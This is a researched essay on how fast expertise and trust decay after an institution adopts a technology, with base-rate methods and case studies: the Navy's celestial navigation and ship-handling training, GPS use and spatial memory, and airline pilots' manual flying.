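# How quickly institutions lose expertise or trust after adopting a technology: historical cases and base rates

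## How skills and trust are lost, and how to time the loss

An institution that adopts a new technology can lose expertise and trust, both of which take years to build. Expertise can fade because people who did the work by hand practice it less and newcomers may never learn it. In time, the organization may be unable to do the work without the tool. The people who depend on the institution may also trust it less when the technology fails. Psychologists have measured the fading of unpracticed skills since the early 1900s, and economists have tried to estimate how quickly shipyards and aircraft factories lose the benefit of experience.

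The subject has drawn new attention because some models of AI risk describe a cascade, in which one loss causes further losses in other skills, people or institutions. Such a model has to specify how fast these losses happen. One version might have a profession's expertise disappearing in five years, and another in forty. Past experience can help us choose between them, but only if we first separate the several processes that "expertise disappearing" covers, because they run at very different rates.

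### Three levels of lost expertise

The smallest unit that can lose a skill is one person. Skill decay is the decline in a person's performance after a period without practice. It is timed from the last practice session, and the experiments described below indicate that it happens over months.

A profession loses expertise when it stops training successors, and the speed of the loss depends on how long careers last. Suppose members work for forty years and their ages are spread evenly, so about 2.5 percent retire each year. If training in some skill stops today and nobody forgets it, half the members still have it after twenty years, and the last of them retires after forty. Growth makes the share fall much faster. If the same profession doubles in size over five years by hiring people who never learned the skill, fewer than half its members have it by the end. The same mechanism can therefore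 produce both of the imagined timescales, depending on hiring.

Organizational forgetting is the loss of an organization's ability to do something it once did, through disuse, staff turnover or lost records. It can happen faster than individual forgetting, since a team can scatter while every member remains competent, or more slowly, because manuals and equipment outlast the people who used them. The best-known estimates of its rate come from US wartime shipyards, and they differ widely. The blogger kingcnut, in *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, gives the 1990 estimate by Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple as 15 to 25 percent of production knowledge lost per month, which would halve that knowledge in roughly ten to eighteen weeks. Thompson (2007) used primary records from the National Archives, controlled for changes in what the yards were building, and found rates that were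 much smaller and "may well be zero". Even the 3 to 6 percent a month that kingcnut attributes to the revised work implies a half-life of one to two years. The rate is hard to estimate partly because staff turnover and individual skill decay look alike in production figures. Brachet and David (2011), in *On The Determinants of Organizational Forgetting*, separated the two in data on ambulance companies and found that individual skill loss made a sizable contribution.

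Another distinction applies at all of these levels. Deskilling happens when people lose a skill because a tool now does the work that kept it in practice. Never-skilling happens when newcomers don't acquire a skill because they learned the work with the tool. The word "deskilling" is old, but *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* credits the physicians Tyler Berzin and Eric Topol with introducing the two terms together, along with "mis-skilling", which means learning a tool's errors.

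A researcher can detect deskilling by testing the same people before and after they adopt the tool. To detect never-skilling, the researcher has to compare newcomers with earlier newcomers at the same stage, because people who never learned the skill have no earlier performance to measure. Records of those earlier newcomers often don't exist.

Whether people lost a skill or never learned it also affects how easily it can be restored. Tatel (2023), in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, recounts some of the earliest experiments, in which psychologists used themselves as subjects. One of them, Swift, practiced typing for 50 days, stopped for a little over two years, and then retrained for 11 days. Across these early studies, relearning took less time than learning had. People who never had the skill lack this head start and need a teacher, so it matters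 whether a reserve of practitioners survives, meaning people or organizations that kept practicing the old skill and can teach it.

### Bainbridge's argument about automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) gives the standard explanation of why automation in particular causes these losses. It deals mainly with the control rooms of industrial process plants, where computers had taken over routine adjustments to variables such as temperature and flow.

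The argument begins with designers, who automate the tasks that are easy to specify and leave operators to monitor the automatic system and take over when it goes wrong. Taking over requires controlling the process by hand. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting smoothly, with few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and makes it oscillate around the target. This skill deteriorates without use, so a veteran who has spent years monitoring may perform like a beginner. If the process then oscillates, the operator cannot easily tell whether the plant is faulty or the correction was clumsy.

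Operators who take over must also diagnose the problem. They can readily recall the knowledge this requires only if they use it often, and they build it only by acting on the process and seeing what happens. Classroom instruction is a poor substitute. Operators take over when conditions are abnormal, which is when they need more skill than usual. They also cannot be relied on to spot trouble early, because even highly motivated people cannot keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when almost nothing is happening on it.

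Bainbridge also saw the generational problem, decades before anyone called it never-skilling. The first automated plants were staffed by former manual operators and were "riding on their skills", which later operators could not be expected to have. This leads to the paper's last irony, that the most successful automated systems, which seldom need a human, may need the largest investment in human training. Bainbridge suggested a short period of hands-on control in each shift or, failing that, simulator practice, though no simulator can present a fault that nobody has foreseen.

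This reasoning draws on scattered experiments and plant experience and includes no rates, so it gives good reason to expect a loss of skill but can't show whether the loss takes two years or twenty. It also implies that the loss will be hard to see, since nobody tests the operator's skill while the automation works.

*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) models how much human practice an organization pays for alongside an automated error checker. In its example, which uses invented numbers, the organization that catches more errors in normal operation catches fewer when the checker first fails. With the best checker, an organization normally catches 99.3 percent of errors, but it pays for no routine practice and catches only 21.5 percent when the checker first fails. With the weakest checker, the figures are 86.8 percent and 75 percent.

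### How fast an unpracticed skill fades

Skill loss has been measured directly in individuals. In *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998) pooled 189 independent results from about fifty studies and analyzed 178 of them after removing 11 outliers. In these studies, people learned a task, went without practice for a known interval, and were tested again.

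To combine tests with different scoring systems they used an effect size called *d*:

*d* = (average score after the gap − average score just after training) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely people's scores spread around the average. A *d* of −1 means that the average person now scores lower than about 84 percent of people did just after training. The abstract gives a loss of −1.4 after more than a year without practice, which places the average person below about 92 percent of just-trained scores. The discussion section wrongly describes this as performing at "less than 92%" of the original level. The results table, however, gives −1.27 for gaps of more than a year, based on three data points covering 275 people.

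The average loss after a year is large, but its exact size is poorly known. The loss also doesn't grow steadily over shorter gaps. It is 1.01 after one to seven days, 0.65 after one to three months, and 1.39 after three to six months. The figure is lower at one to three months because the studies at each interval used different tasks, not because people regain skill by going longer without practice.

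The kind of task made a considerable difference:

| Kind of task | Average *d* across all intervals |
|---|---|
| Scored on accuracy | −1.00 |
| Scored on speed | −0.32 |
| Cognitive (problem solving, decisions) | −1.15 |
| Physical (strength, coordination) | −0.75 |

Accuracy and mental work faded fastest, which is a concern because operators need diagnosis and judgment when automation fails. Findings on fixed sequences, such as preflight checks, are less consistent. Arthur and colleagues found that people retained these better than open-ended tasks, contrary to their prediction, and suspected that an imbalance in the sample was responsible. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, another meta-analysis, found that people retained open-ended tasks better.

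*Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a much larger review of skills with a physical component, combined 1,344 effect sizes from 457 reports. The loss grew by 0.08 standard deviations a month for accuracy and 0.06 for speed. People lost half their training gains after about six and a half months for accuracy and thirteen months for speed. Tatel, whose dissertation is on the same subject, also reran the 1998 method on older studies of such skills alone. The loss within the first week was 0.13 standard deviations for accuracy, compared with 1.01 for all tasks in the original. Much of the early drop in the 1998 figures probably reflects laboratory exercises such as memorizing nonsense syllables.

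These rates don't carry over straightforwardly to a surgeon or an air traffic controller. About 88 percent of the 1998 data came from laboratories, where people typically learned a task briefly and then stopped altogether. Professionals have years of practice and usually still use their skills occasionally, and Tatel found that even infrequent opportunities to perform slowed the loss of accuracy. That suggests skills decay more slowly in working life. But many retention tests ran over several trials, so people were relearning while the researchers measured them, which would hide part of the loss.

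Only 14 of the 493 retention intervals in the dissertation exceeded a year. Extending the monthly rate to five years would give a loss of almost five standard deviations, far more than people had gained, so the rate of loss must slow at some point. The experiments do support the conclusion that a person who stops practicing completely can lose much of a recently learned skill within a year or two. A forecast of forty years therefore makes sense only if people keep practicing or if it describes the turnover of a profession.

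### Stated trust and behavioral trust

Trust should be divided similarly, into stated and behavioral trust. Stated trust is the confidence people report in surveys about a bank, a government or the press. Behavioral trust is what people do when they have something to lose if they are wrong, such as leaving their savings in the bank or accepting a vaccine for their child. Withdrawing the money or refusing the vaccine is evidence that they have lost that trust.

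People's stated trust in an institution can differ from their behavior for several reasons. One is that they may have no alternative. Someone may sincerely distrust banks and still keep a salary in one, because employers pay into accounts and the state insures deposits. Legal requirements can also keep vaccination rates steady while confidence drops. Finally, survey answers have no consequences for the respondent, who may use a question about "the government" to express a view of the party in power.

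Behavior can also change when beliefs do not. A depositor who thinks a bank is sound still has reason to withdraw money if other depositors seem likely to withdraw theirs first, and a parent may miss a child's vaccination because the clinic has closed. Surveys also usually measure trust in banks in general, whereas a run hits one bank.

The apparent speed of a loss also depends on how it is measured. Withdrawals show up within hours, while an annual survey cannot register a change faster than a year. If trust reportedly "collapsed in a week" in one case and "eroded over thirty years" in another, the difference may be due as much to the measures as to the institutions.

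### Base rates and reference classes

A base rate is how often, or how fast, something happened across a set of comparable past cases, called the reference class. Suppose a builder promises a new kitchen in six weeks. If 14 of the last 20 kitchens in the same apartment block took more than ten weeks, the base rate for an overrun of more than four weeks is 70 percent, and the 20 kitchens are the reference class. Counting only kitchens where the builder moved no walls may give a much lower figure, which is also valid, but for a narrower reference class.

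The same problem arises with technologies, where there are fewer cases and they differ more from one another. A reference class of tools that removed nearly all practice will show faster loss than one that includes tools people used occasionally, and a class drawn from famous disasters will overstate how often loss occurs. The timing of loss depends on how completely the tool displaced practice, how fast the workforce turned over, and whether anyone kept testing how well people performed without the tool. A past case is a useful guide to AI if it resembles the present one in these respects.

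### Dating a case

Comparing cases requires the same dates from each.

| Date | What to look for | What blurs it |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption | The purchase, the rule change, or the year most of the institution used the tool | Early and late adopters can be decades apart |
| End of routine practice or training | The last syllabus, examination or shift that required the old skill | Practice often dwindles without a formal end |
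| First evidence of loss | A poor test result, an accident, a fall in a survey or in use | The loss began at some unknown earlier point |
| Recognition | An official finding, a public admission, a new rule | Insiders may know long before the public |
| Recovery | Performance or trust back at its former level | Recovery may be partial, or may never come |

Three intervals measure the timing of loss and recovery. Time to loss is the time from adoption to the first evidence that skill or trust has fallen. Detection lag is the time from when the loss or fault arises to when the institution or the public recognizes it. Recovery time is the time from that recognition to when skill or trust is restored.

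A hypothetical plant shows how much the choice of dates affects the result. The plant automates in 2000 and ends manual shifts in 2003. Its operators pass a test of hand control in 2006 and fail one in 2010. Managers acknowledge the problem in 2012, and by 2015 the operators pass again. The time to loss, counted from automation to the failed test, is ten years. Counted from the end of practice, the operators lost the skill after three to seven years, and this is the figure to compare with the laboratory results. The detection lag, from the loss of the skill to the managers' acknowledgement, is two to six years, and the range would be wider without the 2006 test.

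The date when practice ended is usually the hardest to find, because institutions seldom record what their staff have stopped doing. Nuclear power is an exception. Gan and Gan report that US reactor operators must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter to keep an active license, so a lapse leaves a record. Recognition can also come late because the people losing a skill may not notice the loss. *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development* (Macnamara, Berber and colleagues, 2024) raises that possibility for workers with AI assistants, though on theoretical grounds.

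If a skill is still lost twelve years after the loss was recognized, the case shows only that recovery takes more than twelve years. Excluding such cases because they have no end date would leave only the successful recoveries and make recovery look faster than it is.

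## Navigation at sea after GPS

Before satellites, a navigator out of sight of land worked out the ship's position from the sun and stars. The US Navy phased out teaching this to its officers after GPS came into service, then partly resumed it. Officials have given dates for both the end of the training and its return, which is unusual for a lost skill.

### What a sextant fix requires

A sextant is a hand-held instrument that measures the angle between the horizon and a star, a planet or the sun. The navigator also needs the exact time of the measurement and a nautical almanac, which lists the positions of these bodies in the sky at that time. The angle, the time and the almanac together place the ship on a large circle on the Earth's surface, because the star appears at the same height from every point on that circle. On a chart, the short piece of the circle near the ship's estimated position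 looks like a straight line. A second star gives a second line, and the ship is where the two lines cross.

Navigators call the step from angle to line "sight reduction", and it is laborious by hand. According to the Associated Press' *Naval Academy reinstates celestial navigation*, students at the US Naval Academy in the 1990s worked from volumes of tables and sometimes entered 20 figures for a single star. Ryan Rogers, an instructor there, said a skilled navigator is accurate to about 1.5 miles. Another instructor, Alex Reardon, gave a figure of several miles in HeraldNet's *Naval Academy students again learn to sail by the stars*. GPS is accurate to within yards.

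### How the Navy stopped teaching it

GPS reached full operational capability on April 27, 1995 (Whiting, 2020, *GPS celebrates 25th year of operation*). But the Navy had used an earlier satellite system, Transit, since 1964, so by 1995 officers had probably been relying on the stars less and less for years.

The U.S. Naval Academy began reviewing its curriculum in 1996. Its Board of Visitors recommended dropping celestial navigation because it was "seldom used in the fleet", the sailing magazine Ocean Navigator reported, and an associate dean compared the subject to the slide rule. In 1998 the Academy's superintendent consulted ship commanders, cut the required sophomore course and added lessons on computer navigation.

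Sources disagree about when the Naval Academy stopped teaching celestial navigation. The Associated Press reports that students learned it for more than a century "until 1998", while *Charting a New Course* (Arneson, 2015), the Navy's own account, says that the Academy removed the subject in 2006. Both dates seem to be right, with the required course ending in 1998 and the remaining practical teaching in 2006. *Despite buzz. Navy will still teach stars*, published in Ocean Navigator at the time of the 1998 decision, explains that the Academy was handing the calculations over to software but would go on teaching the sextant. A Baltimore newspaper had misread the announcement, and national coverage followed its version. The Associated Press story also mentions that some lessons continued after 1998 and ended within a few years.

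Even then, the Academy may have kept some teaching of celestial navigation. A spokeswoman told Ocean Navigator in 2013 that students no longer learned to use the sextant but still got an overview of the theory.

The NROTC, the Navy's training program at civilian universities, dropped celestial navigation in 2000, and Officer Candidate School did not teach it. The Navy ended all celestial training in the fleet in 2006. By then, the fleet had largely stopped practicing it. Rogers studied the stars for two weeks at a naval base in 2004 before joining a cruiser as a navigator, and never needed a sextant aboard.

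### A limited recovery

The Navy restored training in celestial navigation in 2011 for navigators and assistant navigators on surface ships. The Academy resumed lessons in the summer of 2015, and the class of 2017 was the first in years to graduate with formal instruction in the subject.

That instruction takes up three hours of a broader navigation course and consists of slides, homework and tests on the theory. Students do not learn to take a sight with a sextant or calculate a line of position from it, which is most of what a celestial navigator does, as Ocean Navigator pointed out. Outside the classroom, nearly 600 students a summer see celestial navigation on training cruises, according to Arneson, and the offshore sailing team uses it in a race to Bermuda. The Navy's school for surface officers in Newport, Rhode Island, provided 26 hours of classroom work and sextant practice.

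The Navy also planned advanced training for enlisted quartermasters, who assist with navigation. The training would include the sextant, and the Navy expected the curriculum to be ready in 2016. Three university NROTC units began pilot courses in 2015. By September 2018 the NROTC had brought back celestial navigation, according to the U.S. Naval Institute.

Most press coverage attributed the change to the threat of cyberattacks, though a Navy spokeswoman denied that this was behind the Academy's decision. The risk of equipment failure was reason enough for the change. Reardon had served on a ship that lost all power when its generators flooded, and recalled being "not very comfortable" with celestial navigation at the time. No accident seems to have prompted the Navy to act. The closest candidate, the grounding of the minesweeper USS Guardian on a Philippine reef in 2013, happened after the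 Navy had already retrained its navigators. The crew were relying entirely on GPS, and their digital chart showed the reef in the wrong place. A star sight would have been little help, since it might be off by a mile or more. The crew needed to check the chart against the lighthouses, but they didn't.

The Academy could rebuild its lessons quickly because other schools had kept teaching celestial navigation. The US Merchant Marine Academy, which trains officers for civilian ships, never stopped, and one of its instructors, Timothy Tisch, shared his materials. Its students have to pass a Coast Guard examination that puts heavy weight on celestial navigation to earn a third mate's license, so in 2013 they were studying it five hours a week. Maritime academies in Maine and Massachusetts also taught it.

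A volunteer reserve did worse than licensing exams, which produce new practitioners every year, because a club of retired experts shrinks unless it recruits. Terry Carraway, a retired Navy captain, founded the Navigation Foundation in the early 1980s to keep in touch with people who had taught celestial navigation, in case a national emergency forced the government to shut GPS down. At its peak it had more than 500 navigators. It disbanded in 2002, several years before the Navy wanted such people. Carraway told the Associated Press that it disbanded because the old navigators had died.

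The gap in training lasted about five years for ship navigators and about nine for the Academy, but these dates don't show how fast the Navy lost the skill. Nobody seems to have tested how well officers could take a sight before, during or after the gap. Rogers's description, that new lieutenants "don't have that instruction", fits never-skilling better than deskilling. The Navy also resumed training while it still had some of its own people who had learned the old way. A student who took the required course in 1997 would have been only about twelve years into a naval career in 2011. After a gap of thirty years, the Navy would have had to depend entirely on outsiders.

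### Ship-handling and the 2017 collisions

GPS gives a crew the ship's position, but officers still have to steer safely through traffic. In this case, the Navy automated the teaching of that skill.

Surface warfare officers drive the Navy's ships and later command them. Until 2003, new ones took a six-month course in classrooms and simulators. The Navy then replaced the course with software that they were supposed to study aboard their first ship. The Navy estimated that this saved about $50 million a year, according to *Navy Readiness* (2019), a report by GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress. In 2010, GAO found that the Navy had no measure of how the change affected officers' performance. The Navy agreed to develop one but didn't, though it returned to classroom and simulator training in late 2010.

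In June 2017 the destroyer USS Fitzgerald collided with a container ship off Japan, and seven sailors died. Two months later the USS John S. McCain collided with a merchant ship near Singapore, and ten died. In its internal reviews, the Navy listed deficiencies in officers' ship-driving training and experience among many contributing factors.

The Navy then tested its junior officers systematically for the first time. From January to March 2018, inspectors ran 164 of them through scenarios in bridge simulators. All 164 officers were on their first tour and had recently qualified as officer of the deck, the person who leads the team driving the ship. Three inspectors from outside the officer's chain of command judged each performance.

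| Result | Officers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No concerns | 27 | 16% |
| Some concerns | 108 | 66% |
| Significant concerns | 29 | 18% |

Navy Times reported from an internal message that the officers knew the international rules for avoiding collisions but had trouble applying them, especially in poor visibility. They also struggled with radar. Most kept clear of other ships, but those who got into immediate danger often couldn't get out of it.

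Vice Admiral Richard Brown, who released the results to the fleet, called them "sobering". After they reached the press, he defended them, telling The Washington Times (2018) that ship commanders had tried to put forward their most experienced officers, but the Navy refused because it wanted to test its "most junior qualified officers". Some had been qualified for only a few weeks.

This is a reasonable explanation for many of the middling scores, since beginners are usually not very good, but it explains the bottom group less well. These officers were already allowed to take charge of a warship's bridge, and officials at the Navy's school told GAO that the 29 probably should not have qualified.

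The results are evidence of low skill in 2018, but they can't show a decline because no earlier baseline exists. Officers given the same scenarios in 2002 might have done much better, or about the same. Brown said the purpose of the exercise was to establish a baseline.

The software doesn't explain the early 2018 results well, because the first-tour officers tested then had almost certainly joined after late 2010, when classroom training was back. The officers who had learned from software were in mid-career by 2018, and the inspectors didn't test them. The Navy did have some worries about this group, and in its 2017 reviews it recommended extra training for officers who had qualified without classroom instruction in radar plotting and electronic charts.

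A lack of practice at sea is at least as plausible a cause. In 2019, GAO held group discussions with officers on 12 ships, including 12 discussions with junior officers. In one of these 12, junior officers reported qualifying without ever having stood a watch at sea. In five, they described colleagues on ships under repair who qualified despite having few chances to practice. The ships were not a representative sample, so these accounts do not show how common the problem was.

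### How long a repair takes to show

By July 2019 the Navy had checked 38 more officers and found no improvement. All 38 had taken the basic course in 2017, before the Navy changed it, so their scores did not test the new training, although Navy Times presented them as flat despite heavy spending on reform. The officers had been through two years of heightened attention to safety, which evidently didn't help much. The first graduates of the expanded course would not be available for the same check until at least 2022.

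In mid-2018 the school gave its check to 18 students who had completed a pilot version of a new ship-driving course and had never served at sea. In some cases they did better than qualified officers with more than a year at sea. The standard version of the course ran for four weeks. This suggests that a person can learn the tested skills in weeks, though these students trained in simulators and took the test in one, presumably while the lessons were fresh.

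Senior Navy officials said it could take 16 years or more to know whether the new training had worked, because officers become commanding officers about 16 years into their careers. GAO objected that most surface warfare officers leave before advancing past their first junior role, and that officers in that role do most of the ship driving. The Navy could therefore learn a lot within a few years if it kept giving the same test. As of 2019, it planned to replace the test after 2021, which would have made later scores hard to compare with the 2018 baseline.

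To restore the training, the Navy planned to triple the required ship-driving hours, from 174 before the collisions to 535, and to spend $467.5 million on new courses and simulators through fiscal year 2025. Seven years of software training would have saved a similar amount, about $350 million at the Navy's own rate, though the two sums don't cover the same things.

### Drivers who use GPS every day

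Unlike the laboratory studies of skill decay, the Navy cases don't include measurements of the same people at two points in time. *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation* (Dahmani and Bohbot, 2020) is the best-known attempt to provide such measurements for GPS. The study included 50 healthy adults aged 19 to 35 who drove in Montreal at least four days a week. Interviewers asked how much each person had used GPS over the years and estimated lifetime hours from the answers.

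The drivers then explored two virtual mazes without any aid. One had 12 paths leading out from a center, with mountains, trees and pyramids in the distance. The paths appeared in neighboring pairs, and one path in each pair hid an object. Drivers could learn the object's location relative to the landmarks ("just right of the pyramids") or learn a turn ("when I see the pyramids, go left"). The researchers then paired each path with its other neighbor. Drivers who had learned the location could still find the object, while those who had learned the turn tended to go wrong. Each driver did two rounds of this test. After exploring the other maze, the drivers drew a map of it and described the landmarks they had noticed and used.

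About three years later, Dahmani and Bohbot invited all the participants back. They had not planned this follow-up from the start, and many participants had been students who had since moved away. Only 13 returned. The researchers compared each person's change in performance with their hours of GPS use in between, adjusting for their first score and earlier GPS use.

These are some of the correlations, on a scale from −1 to 1. A negative number means people who used GPS more did worse or, in the follow-up, declined more. Asterisks mark correlations that Dahmani and Bohbot counted as statistically significant.

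| Measure | Lifetime GPS hours (50 drivers) | GPS hours since first visit (13 drivers) |
|---|---|---|
| First round with new pairs | −0.22* | 0.05 |
| Second round with new pairs | −0.08 | −0.68* |
| Map drawing | −0.22* | −0.52* |
| Landmarks used | −0.21* | −0.32* |
| Landmarks noticed | −0.26* | −0.57 |

The correlations among the 50 are weak. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, which for −0.22 is about 5 percent. The follow-up correlations are much larger, but they come from only 13 people. With a group that small and two adjustments, chance alone gives a correlation beyond 0.6 in either direction about one time in twenty. Dahmani and Bohbot's range of plausible values for the −0.68 runs from −0.91, a very strong relationship, to −0.10, almost none. The results for the new pairs also differ between the two halves of the study. Among the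 50, GPS use goes with worse scores in the first round, while among the 13 it goes with decline only in the second round.

The follow-up's results are probably not all due to chance. It tested 11 measures of navigation against two measures of GPS use, giving 22 correlations, of which about one should be significant by chance. Seven were significant by the researchers' standard, and four were stronger than 0.6. But the measures overlap, so this is weaker evidence than seven separate findings would be.

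Causation could also run the other way, since people with a poor sense of direction may use GPS more because they need it. Dahmani and Bohbot considered this unlikely because heavier users did not rate their sense of direction any lower. However, self-ratings were a poor guide to ability in this study. They were not significantly related to performance in one maze, and in the other, people who rated themselves highly did worse in the second round with new pairs. Dahmani and Bohbot judged a causal effect likely but warned against drawing strong conclusions from so few people.

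Even if GPS use did cause the decline, the correlations indicate only that heavier users lost more than lighter users, not how much an average driver loses in a year. This makes it hard to use GPS data to set a forgetting rate, as some modeling of AI risk has done.

Larger studies since then have found weaker effects. *GPS use and navigation ability*, a meta-analysis by Miola, Muffato and colleagues, covered 23 studies on land, 18 of them with usable numbers. GPS use had a weak negative correlation with knowledge of the surroundings (−0.18) and with self-rated sense of direction (−0.25). Its correlation with wayfinding, the ability to choose and follow a route, was 0.07, which is not clearly different from zero. Miola and colleagues rated 69 percent of the studies as having a moderate to high risk of bias. Some of the studies were experiments in which people used GPS to learn a new place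 and then answered questions about it. Learning less about one place while using GPS does not necessarily mean that a person has become worse at finding their way elsewhere.

*Video gaming, but not reliance on GPS, is associated with spatial navigation* (Yavuz, He and colleagues, 2024) tested 822 people in the US with a mobile game that predicts real-world wayfinding, and found no significant link between performance and reliance on GPS. *How is GPS used?* (Topete, He and colleagues, 2024) did find a link. Among 61 people who learned the layout of a virtual environment, those who felt more dependent on GPS did worse (a correlation of −0.34). The correlation with how often they used GPS for turn-by-turn directions was weaker (−0.23) and not statistically significant. If using GPS eroded the skill, actual use should matter at least as much as feeling dependent, so this result fits somewhat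 better with weak navigators relying more on GPS. Topete and colleagues left both explanations open, along with a third in which weak navigation and reliance on GPS reinforce each other.

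## Hand-flying by airline pilots after cockpit automation

Unlike the Navy's officers, who stopped learning the old skill, airline pilots still train to fly by hand, but they usually fly that way for only a few minutes of each flight, around takeoff and landing. Their skill has also been measured better than navigation at sea, because researchers have switched off the automation in simulators and recorded how working pilots coped.

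### What the automation took over

Airliners have had autopilots for decades, but early ones needed a pilot to enter each command. The larger change began in the late 1970s, when rising oil prices and advances in microprocessors led to airliners that two pilots could fly without a flight engineer. Ebbatson's (2009) doctoral thesis, *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, describes the new systems. Screens of processed information replaced scattered gauges. Autopilots and autothrottles, which control engine power, could now fly climbs, descents and landings. The flight management computer took over navigation, so pilots could enter a whole route before departure and the computer would direct the autopilot along it.

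US rules generally keep the autopilot off for the first 500 feet after takeoff, according to *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016), by the US Transportation Department's Office of Inspector General. At cruising altitudes above 29,000 feet, where aircraft may pass only 1,000 feet above one another, airlines require pilots to use the autopilot. Senior officials at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) estimated that pilots use automation 90 percent of the time, but no industry-wide analysis supported the figure. The 66 pilots in Ebbatson's study, who worked for a British low-fare airline, averaged 25 flights in the previous month but had flown an average of only three approaches largely by hand.

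Pilots first reported losing manual skill within about a decade of the change, though these reports were opinions rather than test results. Ebbatson describes a 1985 survey of pilots who had recently moved to the Boeing 767, one of the new types. More than 80 percent strongly agreed that the technology could erode manual skill, and 63 percent thought their own had suffered. Most were hand-flying as much as they could to stay in practice.

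### Testing 747 pilots without the automation

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 working airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*. The pilots averaged 17,844 hours of flying, about a quarter of it in aircraft without a flight management computer. All had trained thoroughly in flying on basic instruments.

The pilots flew an arrival at an airport that most of them did not know, then an approach to the runway, then a missed approach, which means abandoning the landing and climbing away. They flew the arrival at three levels of automation, from highest to lowest: with the autopilot, by hand with a flight director (a display that shows which control movements to make), and by hand using only the basic instruments. They flew the approach and missed approach only by hand. An error meant straying more than 10 knots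 from an assigned speed, more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude, or off the edge of the course indicator's scale.

| Phase and error | Autopilot | By hand, with flight director | By hand, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival: course | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| Arrival: speed | 8% | 23% | 15% |
| Arrival: altitude | 2% | 10% | 10% |
| Approach: left or right of the runway path | – | 0% | 6% |
| Approach: above or below the glide path | – | 0% | 13% |
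| Approach: speed | – | 0% | 6% |
| Approach: altitude | – | 0% | 0% |
| Missed approach: course | – | 6% | 13% |
| Missed approach: speed | – | 6% | 38% |
| Missed approach: altitude | – | 0% | 6% |

Casner and colleagues concluded that hand control and instrument scanning were mostly intact. That is fair for the arrival and approach, where the differences between levels of automation were not statistically significant. The missed approach is an exception. Without the flight director, pilots missed 12 of 32 speed assignments, compared with 2 of 32 with it. (The paper's text has these the wrong way round, but its table is clear.)

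Pilots had more trouble keeping track of where they were. For this test they navigated with ground radio beacons and paper charts instead of the flight management computer. Nearly all could tune a beacon and fly to it, so they had not forgotten how to work the equipment. But only one of the 16 made no errors. Seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing, six flew the wrong heading afterwards, and three descended below the minimum altitude.

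Casner and colleagues also disabled the computer that warns of instrument failures, then introduced three faults. In two, the pilot's own altimeter or heading indicator was wrong while others in the cockpit were right. In the third, a blockage made every airspeed reading wrong.

| | Altimeter | Heading indicator | All airspeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said something was wrong | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| Checked other instruments | 69% | 63% | 94% |
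| Diagnosed the fault | 81% | 56% | 94% |
| Consequence | 75% left their altitude | 38% left their heading | 94% set off the stall warning |

In the airspeed failure, 14 of the 16 pilots correctly lowered the nose at the first stall warning, but only five added thrust. Half the pilots had at most two warnings before they resolved the problem, while the other half had four to 13. Pilots who had practiced with puzzling instruments in their airline's refresher training did no better than the rest.

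Casner and colleagues tested these pilots only once, and nobody had tested them before they moved to automated aircraft. The study therefore gives no rate of decline, although one model of AI risk takes a monthly forgetting rate from it. Some of the pilots may have been just as poor at diagnosing faults twenty years earlier.

Practice may also partly explain the contrast between control and thinking. Eleven of the 16 pilots at least sometimes hand-flew with the flight director to maintain their skills, but none practiced navigating by beacon. An older experiment suggests that practice isn't the whole explanation. As Casner and colleagues recount, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer (1971) trained pilots to proficiency, stopped their flying completely and tested them four months later. The pilots' control skills had held up well, but their memory for procedures and other mental skills had deteriorated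 significantly. This agrees with the laboratory finding that people lose mental skills faster than physical ones.

Casner and colleagues suspected that pilots could preserve the mental skills by following along as the computer navigated. During the flights, an experimenter asked the pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). The researchers proposed that years of inattention may have weakened these pilots' skills, but poor concentration during the flights could also explain their worse performance.

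### Recent practice and total experience

If hand-flying skill fades without use, recent practice should matter more than total experience. Ebbatson tested this on the 66 pilots and later published the results in a journal article with colleagues (2010). The pilots flew a Boeing 737 simulator with one engine shut down and no autopilot, autothrottle or flight director. They followed a radio beam toward the runway in a crosswind, but cloud hid the runway and they had to climb away.

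An examiner rated 78 percent of the pilots as good and the rest as tolerable but weak. All had passed their annual license check just beforehand, so the study probably understates how much pilots vary. Total flying hours did not predict any measure of performance. Pilots who had flown more approaches by hand in the past month held their speed more steadily on the approach, with a correlation of −0.44 between recent approaches and variation in speed.

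Ebbatson concluded that recent practice mattered more than career hand-flying experience, but the statistical evidence is weaker than it looks. Of the 74 performance measures, three or four should pass a significance test by chance. Twelve were related to recent practice, and six to career hours in less automated aircraft. However, the reported probabilities imply a more lenient test for recent practice (one-sided instead of two-sided), and only five of the twelve pass the stricter test. The better argument for Ebbatson's conclusion is that career hours were related only to how pilots moved the controls, not to how accurately the aircraft flew.

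Stronger evidence comes from comparing short-haul pilots with long-haul pilots, who land less often. *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots* (Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, 2014) tested randomly chosen pilots from one European airline, who had to land by hand, without a flight director, at the end of a night session.

| | Long-haul captains (27) | Short-haul first officers (30) |
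|---|---|---|
| Average flying hours | 15,020 | 3,374 |
| Average years since flight school | 24.6 | 4.5 |
| Average landings in past 30 days | 3.4 | 16.6 |
| Strayed beyond licensing limits | 7 (26%) | 2 (7%) |

The captains had more than four times the experience and did much worse. They were also twenty years older on average and flew a much heavier aircraft, so lack of practice isn't the only possible explanation. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016, *Flying the Needles*) addressed part of this problem by testing 126 randomly selected pilots, including captains and first officers from both long-haul and short-haul fleets. Fleet was the strongest predictor of performance, and long-haul pilots did worse. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total hours or time since flight school.

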